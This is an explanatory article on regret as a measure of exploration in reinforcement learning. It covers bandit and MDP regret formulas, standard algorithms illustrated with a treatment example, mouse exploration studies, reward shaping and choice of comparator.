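# Regret as a measure of exploration in reinforcement learning, and why agents that behave differently can score the same

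## What regret is and how it is calculated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the results of its own actions. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. A policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has observed. Regret is the total reward an agent loses over a run, compared with an optimal policy, because it has to learn which actions are good. It is the standard score for algorithms that must explore. Because regret is a sum of losses, agents that try different things at different times can have the same regret.

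*Thompson Sampling* (Kaufmann, Korda and Munos, 2012) traces the problem to a 1933 paper in which William Thompson modelled the allocation of patients to treatments. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), such work aimed for an "ethical" medical trial, one that yields useful scientific data while doing as little harm as possible to its patients.

Suppose a doctor has two treatments for a long line of patients with the same illness. The standard treatment always brings half a recovery, which scores 0.5. The new treatment brings a full recovery (1) with probability 3/4 and no recovery (0) otherwise, so its average is 0.75. The doctor knows none of these numbers. Exploration means acting to gain information, even if that lowers the immediate reward. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on the information already held. The two conflict because, as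 Foster and Rakhlin stress in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the doctor never sees how a patient would have responded to the treatment not given, so a doctor who always prescribes the standard treatment will never learn that the new one is better.

A problem like this, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions without knowing their average rewards, is called a bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and the actions are called arms. In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions also change a state, such as the patient's condition, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

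### Regret in a bandit

Let T be the number of rounds, μ(best) the average reward of the best arm, and r(1), …, r(T) the rewards the agent receives. Then

Regret = T × μ(best) − E[r(1) + … + r(T)]

where E stands for the average over all the chance involved, both in the rewards and in the agent's choices. A second form is easier to calculate with. The gap of an action, Δ(a), is the expected reward it loses compared with the best action: zero for the new treatment, 0.25 for the standard one. The visit count N(a) is the number of times the agent took action a. Every round goes to some arm, so the visit counts add up to T, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, use this to rewrite regret as a sum over arms:

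Regret = sum over all arms of Δ(a) × E[N(a)]

Suppose the doctor gives four of ten patients the standard treatment and six the new one. The expected total is 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.75 = 6.5. An optimal policy gives all ten the new treatment, for an expected total of 7.5. The loss is 1.0, or 0.25 for each of the four patients given the standard treatment.

The rewards that actually come in may tell another story. If all six patients on the new treatment recover, the total is 8, and the doctor seems to have beaten the optimal policy by half a point. If only three of them recover, the total is 5 and the loss seems to be 2.5. The choices are the same in both cases. Pseudo-regret removes this noise by counting the average reward of each chosen arm in place of the reward it happened to bring. It is the sum of the gaps of the actions taken, here 1.0 whatever happens to the six patients. It still varies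 from run to run, since the doctor's choices depend on earlier outcomes, but its average over runs equals the regret. (Usage is not uniform. *X-Armed Bandits* (2010) gives the name pseudo-regret to the sum for a single run, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi to its average.)

The noise persists in long runs. A doctor who gave the new treatment to 10,000 patients would make no mistakes, yet the number of recoveries would typically differ from 7,500 by about 43. Some definitions of regret include this noise because they compare the agent with whichever arm turned out best on the rewards actually drawn. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer to compare averages. They point out that chance fluctuations alone generally rule out any bound better than order √T on the expected value of the hindsight version, while the version based on averages can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T.

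### Regret when actions change the state

In an MDP, a single action has no fixed gap, because part of its effect comes later. One remedy is to score whole policies. Many problems are divided into episodes. For example, an episode might be one patient's course of treatment over several visits, with the next episode starting afresh with a new patient. The return of an episode is its total reward. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) defines regret as the sum, over episodes, of the difference between the expected return of an optimal policy and that of the policy the agent used. If the best course of treatment has an expected return of 0.9 and the agent's first three policies have expected returns of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its regret after three episodes is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. Like pseudo-regret, this measure leaves out luck with individual patients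 because it compares expected returns.

For problems that never restart, *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) uses a policy's long-run average reward, which is the reward per step it approaches if it runs forever. Regret after T steps is then T times the best achievable average, minus the reward collected. A bad starting state could put the best average out of reach, so *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) considers only communicating MDPs, in which, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other in a finite expected time. The best average is then the same from every starting state. The diameter of the MDP is the longest of these expected times, using the quickest policy for each pair of states. A finite diameter rules out traps, which are states that permanently reduce future reward.

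### Four algorithms

Four simple algorithms come up throughout the literature on regret. An example in which all four have the same unlucky start shows how they differ. The first patient gets the standard treatment and scores 0.5, and the second gets the new treatment and does not recover.

The greedy algorithm always picks the arm with the best average reward so far. After the unlucky start, the averages are 0.5 for the standard treatment and 0 for the new one. The standard treatment always scores exactly 0.5, so the greedy algorithm never tries the new one again and loses 0.25 on every later patient. Foster and Rakhlin use the same two reward distributions to show that the greedy algorithm can fail. The unlucky start has probability 1/4, but the new treatment's average can also drop below 0.5 later, and the chance that it ever does is 1/3 if ties go to the new treatment. *A Tutorial on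 Thompson Sampling* (2017) shows the same failure in ten thousand simulated runs with three arms of average reward 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. After a thousand rounds, some of the greedy runs still had not settled on the best arm. But Hardt and Recht note in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) that the problems on which the greedy algorithm does badly seem to be rare when the agent also sees information about each case before it acts.

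In each round, epsilon-greedy picks an arm uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise does what the greedy algorithm would do. With ε = 0.1 and two arms, the next patient after the unlucky start gets the new treatment with probability 0.05, so the doctor eventually collects enough evidence to correct the first impression. But the random trials never stop, and Osband and colleagues object that the method keeps trying actions that the agent already knows are inferior. In the example, one patient in twenty would get the standard treatment indefinitely, which adds an average regret of 0.0125 per patient. Foster and Rakhlin show that making ε smaller for longer runs, roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), keeps regret from growing faster than about T^(2/3).

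UCB, short for upper confidence bound, steers trials toward arms with little data by adding a bonus to each arm's average. The bonus shrinks as the arm is tried more often, and UCB picks the arm with the highest total. Hardt and Recht give the bonus as √(2 ln(1/δ) / N(a)), where N(a) is the number of times arm a has been tried and δ is a small tolerated chance of error. With δ = 0.05, the bonus after one trial is 2.45. After the unlucky start, the totals are 2.95 for the standard treatment and 2.45 for the new one, so the third patient gets the standard treatment. That second trial of the standard treatment cuts its bonus to 1.73 and its total to 2.23, so the fourth patient gets the new treatment. (The totals exceed 1, the highest possible reward, because the formula is crude for so few trials, but only their order matters.) An arm with a high total is either a good arm or one with few trials,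 and in the second case each new trial brings the total down. Foster and Rakhlin use this to prove that the regret of UCB with A arms grows no faster than √(AT), up to a logarithmic factor.

Thompson sampling also favours uncertain arms, but through random draws instead of a bonus. For each arm, it keeps a probability distribution over the arm's possible average reward. In each round it draws one value from each distribution, picks the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. For rewards of 0 or 1, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts from Beta(1,1), which treats all averages between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the distribution is Beta(S+1, F+1). For a reward of 0.5, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a coin toss to decide whether it counts as a success or a failure,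 each with probability 0.5. After the unlucky start, the new treatment has the distribution Beta(1,2). The next patient gets the new treatment with probability 1/6 if the toss made the standard treatment's first trial a success, and with probability 1/2 if it made it a failure. The overall probability is 1/3, compared with 1/20 for epsilon-greedy and 0 for the greedy algorithm.

### Averages, guarantees and growth

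The greedy algorithm also shows why a single figure for regret may not match any actual run. With 1,000 patients and ties going to the new treatment, about two runs in three end with a pseudo-regret of 0.25, all of it from the one trial of the standard treatment. Nearly all the others end close to 250. The expected regret, which is the average over all runs, is about 83. A high-probability bound applies to single runs and is a value that the loss stays below in, say, 95% of them. For the greedy algorithm in this example, that value could not be much less than 250.

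Both figures are for a single problem with one pair of treatments. Bayesian regret averages over problems as well. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) defines it as the expected regret when a known prior distribution generates the arms' average rewards. The usual alternative is to require low regret on the worst problem in some set, but Osband and colleagues object that this tends to produce algorithms that are too conservative on typical problems.

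Most theoretical results concern how fast regret grows with T. Growth is sublinear if regret divided by T, the average loss per round, goes to zero as T grows. Researchers also call such an algorithm "no-regret", which is a little misleading because total regret usually keeps rising. Sublinear rates can differ widely. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of T is about 14. Hardt and Recht call logarithmic growth the gold standard. An algorithm that has to do well on every problem can't achieve slower growth, because it must do a minimum amount of exploration. But logarithmic bounds depend on the gaps and get worse as the gaps shrink, whereas a √T bound can hold whatever the gaps are. Linear growth usually means that the agent keeps making the same mistake, as the greedy algorithm does in a fixed share of its runs. Hardt and Recht add that even linear growth may be acceptable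 if the gap is too small to notice.

### Simple regret

Sometimes the losses during learning do not matter and only the final decision does. Simple regret is the loss from the one option an agent recommends when it has finished exploring. If a hospital runs a trial and then adopts one of the two treatments, its simple regret is 0 or 0.25, and the results of the patients in the trial do not enter into it. (Some authors use the term for the expected loss in a single round instead.)

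Low cumulative regret helps an agent make good recommendations only up to a point. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the tighter the bound on an agent's cumulative regret, the higher the lowest simple regret it can guarantee. An agent that keeps its losses low seldom tries the arms that look worse, so it has little data to show whether one of them is in fact the best. Over a long run, uniform exploration, which tries every arm equally often, is a good benchmark for simple regret, but it does poorly on cumulative regret, which grows in proportion to T.

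### Why regret became the usual score for exploration

Minimising regret is the same as maximising total reward, as Osband and colleagues observe, but regret is measured against an optimal policy, so zero means optimal performance. A total reward of 640 from 1,000 patients means little until one knows that an optimal policy would earn 750 on average. Any reasonable algorithm should bring its regret per episode towards zero, so researchers can compare algorithms by how quickly they do so. A cumulative score also suits medicine because, as Foster and Rakhlin point out, it reflects the quality of all the treatments patients receive, not just the last one.

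Regret is useful for studying exploration mainly because it rises both when an agent explores too little and when it explores too much, and it measures both mistakes in the same unit. Explore-then-commit is the simplest strategy that shows this. It gives each treatment to a fixed number of patients, then gives whichever did better to everyone else. With 1,000 patients, and ties again going to the new treatment, the expected losses are as follows.

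| Trials of each treatment | Loss during the trials | Expected loss from committing to the wrong treatment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 62.4 | 62.6 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 25.6 | 26.9 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| 250 | 62.5 | almost 0 | 62.5 |

Of these four plans, twenty trials of each treatment is easily the best, and we can identify it by its regret without deciding separately how much a wasted trial matters compared with a wrong conclusion. The plans in the first and last rows have almost exactly the same regret, even though one doctor tries each treatment once and the other uses half of all the patients for trials.

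## How different behaviour adds up to the same regret

Of the two trial plans with a regret of about 62.5, one risked a wrong choice for nearly every patient and the other used half of the patients for trials. Different plans often have the same regret because regret in a bandit is a weighted sum of visit counts, and many different lists of counts give the same sum. The proof of that formula is short, and it shows where the details of an agent's behaviour stop affecting the result.

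### From rewards to visit counts

Take a single run of T rounds and write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a. The pseudo-regret can then be rewritten in steps:

Pseudo-regret = T × μ(best) − sum over rounds of μ(arm chosen)

= T × μ(best) − sum over arms of N(a) × μ(a)

= sum over arms of N(a) × [μ(best) − μ(a)]

= sum over arms of N(a) × Δ(a)

The second line groups the rounds by arm. The third uses the fact that the visit counts add up to T, so T × μ(best) equals the sum of N(a) × μ(best) over all the arms. The last line substitutes the definition of the gap. LeanBandits' *Stochastic multi-armed bandits*, part of a project to write bandit theory in the proof-checking language Lean, proves the single-run formula in these four lines.

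Averaging over runs turns pseudo-regret into expected regret and N(a) into the expected visit count. In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvari start instead from the rewards the agent receives, which requires one more step. Given the chosen arm, the expected reward is that arm's mean, so the noise in the rewards averages out. They call the result the regret decomposition lemma and describe it as the basis of almost every proof about stochastic bandits.

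The second line drops the order of the agent's choices, because early and late pulls of the same arm add the same regret. The final sum no longer shows which arms caused the loss. Averaging over runs then hides how much the pull counts vary between runs.

### Five arms and one score

Suppose a bandit has five arms and a run lasts 1,000 rounds. Arms A and E both have an average reward of 0.9, B has 0.8, C has 0.7 and D has 0.5. The gaps are 0 for A and E, 0.1 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.4 for D. Each of the four agents below has a regret of 20.

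| Agent | Pulls of A and E together | Pulls of B | Pulls of C | Pulls of D | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B agent | 800 | 200 (±0.06) | 0 | 0 | 200 × 0.1 = 20 |
| C agent | 900 | 0 | 100 (±0.09) | 0 | 100 × 0.2 = 20 |
| D agent | 950 | 0 | 0 | 50 (±0.14) | 50 × 0.4 = 20 |
| Mixed agent | 870 | 100 (±0.08) | 10 (±0.28) | 20 (±0.22) | 10 + 2 + 8 = 20 |

Each figure in brackets is the approximate 95% margin of error for the agent's estimate of that arm's average reward. The margins are calculated assuming that every reward is 0 or 1 and that the agent decided in advance how many times to pull each arm.

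The B agent has a good estimate of B and no information about C or D. Lattimore and Szepesvari note that an agent can learn about an arm only by playing it when, as here, the average of one arm reveals nothing about the others. The C agent and the D agent each have a usable estimate of one inferior arm and no information about the other two. The mixed agent has tried every arm but has only rough estimates of the inferior ones. Ten pulls of an arm with an average of 0.7 will average 0.9 or more about 15% of the time, so the agent can't safely conclude that C is worse than A.

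These differences would matter if the agents had to use what they had learned for something else. If arms A and E both stopped working after round 1,000, the B agent would still have an arm that it had learned has a mean reward of about 0.8. Of the remaining arms, the D agent would have learned only about D, whose mean reward is about 0.5.

### Equally good arms

The table gives a single figure for A and E because their gaps are both zero, so regret does not depend on how an agent divides its pulls between them. The B agent has a regret of 20 however it splits its 800 pulls between A and E. If it pulls only A, it can estimate A's average to within about 0.02 but has no data on E. If it pulls each 400 times, it can estimate both averages to within about 0.03. Regret also changes little when the averages are nearly equal. If E's average were 0.899, moving all 800 pulls from A to E would add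 only 0.8 to the regret.

Standard algorithms differ in how they split pulls between equally good arms. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, simulated a bandit with two identical arms, using 20,000 runs of 10,000 pulls each. Under UCB, each arm got close to half of the pulls in most runs. Under Thompson sampling, an arm could get anywhere from almost none to almost all of the pulls. Yet both algorithms have zero pseudo-regret in every run, since neither arm is inferior.

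UCB balances the arms because the one with fewer pulls has the larger bonus. Thompson sampling has no such correction. For example, suppose both arms always give a reward of 1. After n pulls of the first arm and m of the second, Thompson sampling picks the first with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 2), so whichever arm is ahead is more likely to get the next pull. Every final split is then equally likely, and in about one run in five, one of the arms gets less than a tenth of the pulls. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes a proof of this kind of uniform spread for a special case of two equal arms with rewards of 0 or 1. More generally, *Thompson sampling: Precise arm-pull dynamics and adaptive inference* (Han, 2026) proves that an arm's number of pulls settles to a predictable value if the arm is inferior or is the only best arm. If several arms tie for best, their shares of the pulls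 stay random however long the run lasts.

Kalvit and Zeevi give the example of a trial of two vaccines that work about equally well. The experimenters want to keep the cost low and estimate how well each vaccine works. Splitting participants unevenly between the vaccines doesn't raise the cost, but it can leave hardly any data on one of them.

Standard confidence intervals can fail when the number of pulls of an arm depends on its earlier rewards, as Yan and Zhong (2026) explain in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*. An arm with an unlucky start tends to get few further pulls, so its average has little chance to recover. Kalvit and Zeevi simulated this with one arm that always paid 0.5 and another that paid 1 or 0 with equal probability. The distribution of the standard test statistic for a difference between the arms was far from the textbook one under Thompson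 sampling, but close to it under UCB.

Yan and Zhong fix Thompson sampling by spreading out its random draws more, or by adding a bonus like UCB's. Over a long run, the algorithm then pulls tied arms equally often, and the usual confidence intervals become valid. It also pulls inferior arms somewhat more often, so its regret is slightly higher. An experimenter who judged the two versions by regret alone would choose the original.

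### How many lists of counts share a score

In the five-arm example, a regret of exactly 20 means that

N(B) + 2 × N(C) + 4 × N(D) = 200

This equation has 2,601 solutions in whole numbers. If we also count the possible splits between A and E, about 2.3 million lists of visit counts give a regret of 20 over 1,000 rounds.

A bandit with K arms has K visit counts. They must add up to T, which removes one degree of freedom, and fixing the regret removes another, leaving K − 2. (If all the arms have the same average, regret is always zero and K − 1 remain.) With the five arms here, three remain. One is the split between A and E. The other two are trades among the inferior arms, since one pull of D adds as much regret as two of C or four of B. A and E make up any difference in the number of rounds.

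Regret limits how many times an agent can have pulled each inferior arm. An agent with a regret of 20 can't have pulled D more than 50 times, C more than 100 times or B more than 200 times. The score alone doesn't set a minimum for any of them, but an agent that also has to do well on other problems must try every arm.

A particular algorithm may use only a small part of this freedom. Han shows that over long runs, standard Thompson sampling for normally distributed rewards pulls each inferior arm about 2σ² ln(T)/Δ² times, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is the same for every arm, the visit counts for B, C and D are in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, or about 114, 29 and 7 for a regret of 20.

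In a single run with two arms, one better than the other, K − 2 is zero and regret determines how many times each arm was pulled. If the gap is 0.1, a regret of 20 means 200 pulls of the worse arm, and two agents with that regret can differ only in when they make those pulls. Expected regret determines only the average count, so one agent might pull the worse arm 200 times in every run, while another pulls it on all 1,000 steps in one run out of five and never in the rest.

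### The same sum in a Markov decision process

Scoring whole policies is one way to deal with actions whose effects come later. Another is to build those effects into the gap. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, do this for communicating MDPs. They define the gap of action a in state s as

Δ(s, a) = g + h(s) − r(s, a) − E[h(next state)]

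Here g is the best achievable average reward per step, r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and h(s) measures how good it is to be in state s. For two states s and s′, h(s) − h(s′) is how much more total reward an optimal policy would eventually collect by starting from s instead of s′. Bellman's optimality equation, the standard condition for optimal behaviour in an MDP, requires at least one action in each state to have a gap of zero and none to have a negative gap.

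Suppose a patient is either well or ill. When the patient is well, the reward is 1 with or without a preventive tablet, but without it the patient is ill the next day. When the patient is ill, treatment gives a reward of 0 and restores health by the next day, while rest gives 0.2 and leaves the patient ill. The best policy prescribes the tablet every day, so g is 1. If we set h to 0 for a well patient, it is −1 for an ill one. The gaps are then 0 for the tablet, 1 for skipping it, 0 for treatment and 0.8 for rest. Skipping the tablet has the largest gap even though it doesn't reduce that day's reward.

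Pseudo-regret is again the sum of the gaps along the run. Sorting the steps by state and action gives

Pseudo-regret = sum over all pairs (s, a) of N(s, a) × Δ(s, a)

where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s. One doctor skips the tablet on five separate occasions and treats the patient straight away each time, for a pseudo-regret of 5 × 1 = 5. Another skips it once, then prescribes five days of rest before treating, for 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5. The first patient has five separate days of illness and the second has six in a row.

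This sum matches ordinary regret because the h terms cancel on average. Each state's h is subtracted when the agent arrives and added when it acts there, so only the terms for the first and last states are left. Boone and Gaujal show that the expected sum differs from ordinary regret by at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of h, which is 1 in the example, however long the run. If a run ends just after a skipped tablet, the sum already includes a gap of 1, although the patient has not yet lost any reward.

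An agent has less control over visit counts in an MDP than in a bandit, because it must enter each state as often as it leaves it, give or take one. If there are S states with A actions each, this constraint and a fixed regret and run length leave S × (A − 1) − 1 free dimensions in the average counts. With one state, this equals the K − 2 of a bandit. The patient example has one free dimension, the trade between skipped tablets and days of rest. An MDP with 100 states and four actions in each has 299.

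For problems divided into episodes, *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (2021) describes a similar gap, the value of acting optimally from a state minus the value of taking a given action there and acting optimally afterwards. It criticizes earlier regret bounds for depending on the gap at each state and action separately and ignoring where the state comes in the MDP.

### Mice with equal scores

Experiments have found that animals can behave differently and still score the same. Chen, Knep and colleagues (2021), in *Sex differences in learning from exploration*, gave 16 male and 16 female mice a two-armed bandit on a touchscreen. On each trial, a mouse poked one of two identical squares with its nose and sometimes received a drop of liquid food. Each side's chance of reward drifted slowly and independently, so the better side could change. Each mouse had eight sessions of up to 300 trials.

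With two arms and fixed payoffs, agents with the same regret would have chosen the worse arm equally often. When payoffs drift, the gap between the arms changes from trial to trial, so agents can reach the same regret with different numbers of worse choices. Choosing the worse arm once when the gap is 0.4 adds as much regret as choosing it four times when the gap is 0.1.

Chen and colleagues compared each mouse's rate of reward with what random choices would have earned in the same session, and found no significant difference between the sexes (p = 0.83). They did not calculate regret, but if the two groups faced similar payoffs, equal reward per trial means equal regret per trial. Total regret could still differ, because males completed about 254 trials per session and females about 299. Chen and colleagues call the performance identical, but a test that finds no significant difference among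 32 animals can't rule out a small one.

The mice's exploration was measured with a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from a sequence of choices. The model has one state for exploration, in which a mouse is equally likely to choose either side, and a separate state for exploiting each side. It classed 72.9% of the males' trials as exploratory and 55.4% of the females', mainly because males explored for longer once they started. After one exploratory trial, the next was also exploratory 92.1% of the time for males and 83.1% for females. At those rates, an average bout of exploration would last about 13 trials for a male and 6 for a female.

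Females seem to have learned more from each exploratory trial. They were more likely than males to repeat a rewarded choice while exploring, and more likely to switch after an unrewarded one. In a learning model that Chen and colleagues fitted to the choices, females had a higher learning rate, so each new result changed their estimates more. In simulations of 10,000 artificial agents on the same task, different combinations of learning rate and randomness could lead to similar rewards. Chen and colleagues suggest that males made up for slower learning by exploring more, though they can't tell whether slow learning prolonged the exploration or exploration slowed the learning.

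The percentages depend on how one defines exploration. The hidden Markov model identifies it by frequent switching, and its labels correlated only moderately with those from a learning model (0.42). Individual mice also varied widely, with about as much variation within each sex as between the sexes.

A larger experiment found the opposite sex difference. Murrell, Legaria and colleagues (2026), in *Sex differences in exploration–exploitation strategies during home-cage decision making*, tested 74 male and 62 female mice on a task in which one side gave food 80% of the time and the other 20%, with the sides swapping after every 20 pellets. Both sexes chose the better side 59.1% of the time. The two sides' chances of giving food always differed by 0.6, so equal accuracy here means equal regret per choice. But males repeated a rewarded choice 88.8% of the time and females 84.6%, which Murrell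 and colleagues interpret as more exploitation by males. They estimate that reliably detecting such a difference takes about 30 mice of each sex, nearly twice as many as Chen and colleagues had. It is therefore still unclear which sex explores more, and the answer may depend on the task.

The same mice had earlier done a version of the task in which the better side always gave food and the other never did. Males again repeated rewarded choices more often than females (82% against 77.1%), but this time they also chose the better side more often (63.9% against 60.6%). In simulations, Murrell and colleagues found that repeating rewarded choices helps more when rewards are certain than when they depend on chance.

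## How the reward function and the comparator determine regret

The regret of a finished run depends on the reward function and the comparator (the policy against which regret is calculated), neither of which the agent chooses. The same behaviour can therefore have very different regrets when these change, and agents can have the same regret even if they behave differently.

### One record under several reward functions

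Suppose the mixed agent from the five-arm example pulled A 800 times, B 100 times, C 10 times, D 20 times and E 70 times. In the table, these counts stay fixed and only the rewards change.

| Change to the rewards | Regret of the same 1,000 pulls |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Add 5 to every reward | 20 |
| Multiply every reward by 10 | 200 |
| Swap the averages of A and D | 332 |
| Give every arm an average of 0.9 | 0 |

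If every reward r becomes c × r + b, with c positive, then b cancels out of each gap and c multiplies it. A regret of 200 on one task can therefore be compared with 20 on another only if both tasks measure reward on the same scale. Swapping the averages of A and D makes A the worst arm, so the agent's 800 pulls of A add 320 to its regret. When all the averages are equal, every record has zero regret, including one with a thousand pulls of D.

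An agent that had learned from the changed rewards might have acted differently. After the swap, most algorithms would have received low rewards from A and moved to another arm. Even a change of scale can alter an algorithm's behavior. UCB's bonus is set for rewards of a certain size, so if the rewards are ten times larger, the differences between arms outweigh the bonus sooner and UCB explores less.

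In an MDP, adding a constant to every reward can also change which policy is best if the agent's actions affect how soon an episode ends. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it gets out of a maze, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. If we add 2 to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step, and the best policy is to stay in the maze as long as possible. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, criticize earlier work on constant shifts for missing this problem.

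### Shaping

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal, but careless shaping changes the goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. If regret were calculated from such rewards, an agent that rode straight to the goal could score worse than one that circled.

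Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any guess at how good the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies the value of rewards for each step of delay.

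For example, suppose an agent at X can leave at once for a reward of 4, or go through Y, which brings 0 on the first step and 10 on the second. There is no discounting, so γ = 1. Let Φ(X) = 2 and Φ(Y) = 7, with a potential of 0 once the agent has left. The shaped totals are

Leaving at once: 4 + (0 − 2) = 2

Going through Y: [0 + (7 − 2)] + [10 + (0 − 7)] = 8

Both totals are 2 lower than before, so leaving at once still has a regret of 6. Φ(Y) has no effect on the total because the agent gains it on arriving at Y and loses it on leaving. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every policy. As Klassen notes, the value of any policy from state s falls by exactly Φ(s). Regret is the difference between two such values, so it doesn't change.

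The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. If leaving at once led to a final state with a potential of 9, its total would be 11 and it would look like the better choice. When this condition holds, the ordering of policies stays the same even if the potential is a bad guess, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look optimal in some MDP.

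The gap used for MDPs in the previous section is closely related. It equals g, the best average reward per step, minus the expected reward after shaping with h as the potential.

Shaping can still change how a learner explores. In the example, the first step towards Y now earns an immediate reward of 5 instead of 0. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studies Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward from each action in each state. Given the same experience, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. The two also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as in epsilon-greedy. Shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the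 initial Q-values. Wiewiora warns that if Q-values start too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Müller and Kudenko tested how much the starting Q-values matter on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal values as the potential. When the Q-values started at −1 or 1, the learner had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0.01, it settled on one quickly. Müller and Kudenko also derived a constant that, when added to the potential, can have the same effect as a better starting value. Adding this constant does not change any policy's regret, but the learner may reach good policies sooner and so have lower total regret.

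### What the reward leaves out

If the reward omits something people care about, so does regret. Suppose the new treatment from the first section causes pain that the doctor's records do not include, and patients would rate that pain as a loss of 0.4. The recorded averages are still 0.5 for the standard treatment and 0.75 for the new one, so a doctor who gives everyone the new treatment has zero regret. With pain included, the new treatment is worth only 0.35, and the same doctor loses 0.15 per patient compared with giving the standard treatment.

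Low regret limits unrecorded harm only if the harm comes from actions that also lose recorded reward. In the five-arm example, an agent with a regret of 20 can have pulled D at most 50 times, so if each pull of D did 5 units of unrecorded damage, the total would be at most 250. If E did the damage instead, regret would not limit it, because E has a gap of zero and the agent could pull it on all 1,000 rounds. Subtracting the harm from the reward would fix this if the designer knew about the harm and could quantify it.

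There is a good case for ignoring whatever does not affect reward. An agent that spends a thousand pulls finding out which of two equally good arms has the noisier rewards has learned something, but nothing that helps it earn more. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) treats the choice of what to learn as a trade-off. An agent can aim for a target policy that is easier to identify than the optimal one, and its regret then has a bound with two parts:

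Regret of the agent ≤ √(bits to learn × total information ratio) + regret of the target policy

The information ratio measures how much reward the agent loses for each bit of information it gains. Suppose there are 1,000 arms, with average rewards drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Identifying the best arm takes about 10 bits, while identifying the best of the first ten takes only 3.3. Playing the best of the first ten instead of the best overall loses about 0.09 per round on average, which may be worthwhile in a short run. An agent that ignored the other 990 arms for this reason would explore less and rightly score better on regret.

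Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, test this defence mathematically. They compare active inference, an approach influential in neuroscience in which an agent values an action for its expected reward plus the information it is likely to bring, with Bayes-UCBVI, an algorithm that explores only according to its uncertainty about future reward. When the reward function stays fixed, seeking information puts the agent at a disadvantage. After N visits, the expected information from another visit shrinks like 1/N, while the likely error in the estimated value shrinks only like 1/√N. The information bonus therefore fades while the agent may still be wrong about which action is best, and its regret can grow linearly. Taking the square root of the information term fixes this, but the guarantee is still no better than Bayes-UCBVI's.

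The result reverses if an adversary chooses a new reward function for each episode after seeing the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI can then have a regret of at least order K/ln(K) over K episodes, which is almost linear, while the repaired information-seeking agent stays near √K. Bayes-UCBVI's allowance for error is reliable for any reward function fixed before the data come in, but an adversary that has seen the data can pick one for which the allowance is too small. If the adversary must fix all the reward functions in advance, changing them between episodes adds no regret. The information-seeking agent's advantage is also limited to methods that tailor exploration to a particular reward, because some older algorithms that track uncertainty about the whole environment can also cope with changing rewards. The defence is therefore sound for a fixed reward function that includes everything that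 matters, but weaker when people may later use the agent's knowledge for something else.

### Compared with whom?

Regret in a bandit usually compares the agent with the best arm, but it can also compare the agent with the best policy in some limited class. Suppose the new treatment cures every young patient and no old one, the standard treatment always brings half a recovery, and half of the patients are young. Either treatment averages 0.5 if everyone gets it. A doctor who gives everyone the standard treatment has zero regret against the class of policies that ignore age. The same doctor has an average regret of 0.25 per patient against a policy that gives the new treatment to the young and the standard one to the old, because that policy averages 0.75.

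*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) measures regret against a human mentor, who shows the agent what to do when it asks. The mentor may not be optimal, so regret can be negative. The doctor in the first section who gave the standard treatment to four of ten patients had an expected total of 6.5 and a regret of 1.0 against the optimal policy. Against a mentor who always gives the standard treatment, for a total of 5, the doctor's regret is −1.5.

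*On Regrets* (Masoumian, 2024) lists several more comparators. External regret compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight, and dynamic regret compares it with the best action in each round. If one arm gives a reward of 1 on odd rounds and 0 on even rounds, and another does the reverse, an agent that always pulls the first arm has zero external regret but a dynamic regret of half the number of rounds. A demanding comparator can also make low regret impossible to guarantee. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear dynamic regret when an adversary chooses the rewards.

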